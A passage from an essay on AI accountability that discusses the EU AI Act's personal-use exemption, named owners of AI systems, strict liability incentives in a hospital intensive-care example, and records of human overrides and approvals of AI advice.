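The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A daughter who puts sensors in her father's flat does not have to train an overseer or keep logs, but a care company using the same sensors would have to if they formed part of a high-risk system. The exemption is reasonable, since inspectors would otherwise have to examine people's homes, and most household systems are not high-risk. But the father is watched just as closely in either case, and the Act's preamble states that using a system may affect people other than the deployer (DATUREX, *Recital 13*, 2024).

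The exemption covers only the person using the system, so the vendor still has its own duties. The user must also obey the ordinary law on negligence, harassment and the care of children. In England, a parent is generally liable for damage by a minor child only if the parent was careless, while French law can make parents pay even if they were not at fault. If a ten-year-old gets the family's AI agent to close the garage door on a neighbour's car, the neighbour would probably have an easier claim in France.

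Courts will not hear complaints about most household decisions, such as keeping a bedroom at 26°C, so only the rest of the family can hold someone to account for them. To do that, relatives must be able to see who changed a setting and safely ask why.

### A named owner

One remedy is to name a person who must answer for each AI system. The forum then has someone to question, and that person has a reason to learn how the system works before something goes wrong. This would help in the hospital, where the receptionist, the manager and the consultant each say someone else decided.

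Ownership becomes a formality if the owner cannot change the system's settings, see its results or stop it. She has been appointed in advance as a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that proving oversight takes more than an organisational chart. It looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for passing problems up and a record of what happened. An owner also needs time, so nobody should own more agents than she can supervise. She should be able to suspend the system without asking anyone, and the organisation should check whether she has ever done so.

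### Strict liability

Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm without proof of carelessness. It would compensate the family of the man who died after the AI system wrongly refused him an intensive-care bed, even if everyone involved took reasonable care. It also gives whoever pays a reason to look for improvements that a court would not have thought to demand.

Liability can reduce accountability to paying compensation. If a hospital's insurer pays each family in return for silence, the hospital may treat wrongful refusals as a running cost, and the families may never learn what happened. Claimants must also still prove what caused the harm and, under the EU's product liability directive, that there was a defect.

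Applying strict liability only to AI could make patients less safe. In the intensive-care example, the system would make about five wrongful refusals a year and doctors would make ten. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the hospital $1 million if it is liable, and three of the doctors' ten are negligent. With strict liability for AI and ordinary negligence law for doctors, the system would cost the hospital $5 million a year and the doctors $3 million. The hospital would save money by leaving the decisions to doctors, even though they would harm twice as many patients. Applying strict liability to both would remove this incentive, but it would be a large change in malpractice law.

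### Records of overrides

A forum can base its questions on records of when people accept or reject an AI system's advice. These records can show that one receptionist overrides the system far more often than her colleagues, or that overrides stopped after a manager complained about delays. They can also protect an employee whose supervisor ignored her objections.

If a hospital records only overrides, it misses the most important mistakes, which are the ones staff approved. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, and receptionists override 20 of those 50. They have then approved 980 refusals, including the other 30 wrong ones. Someone outside the booking team who checked 50 of those approvals at random would have about a four in five chance of finding at least one mistake. The hospital should therefore record approvals too, along with which version of the agent was running.

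If managers only count entries in the log, staff will learn to fill it in for show. They may choose "clinical judgement" from the menu each time, or override the AI in a few harmless cases to look attentive. If managers use the log to find people who slow down the queue, staff will stop overriding the AI. And if only the radiology manager can read the log, no one else will be able to use it to check his settings.
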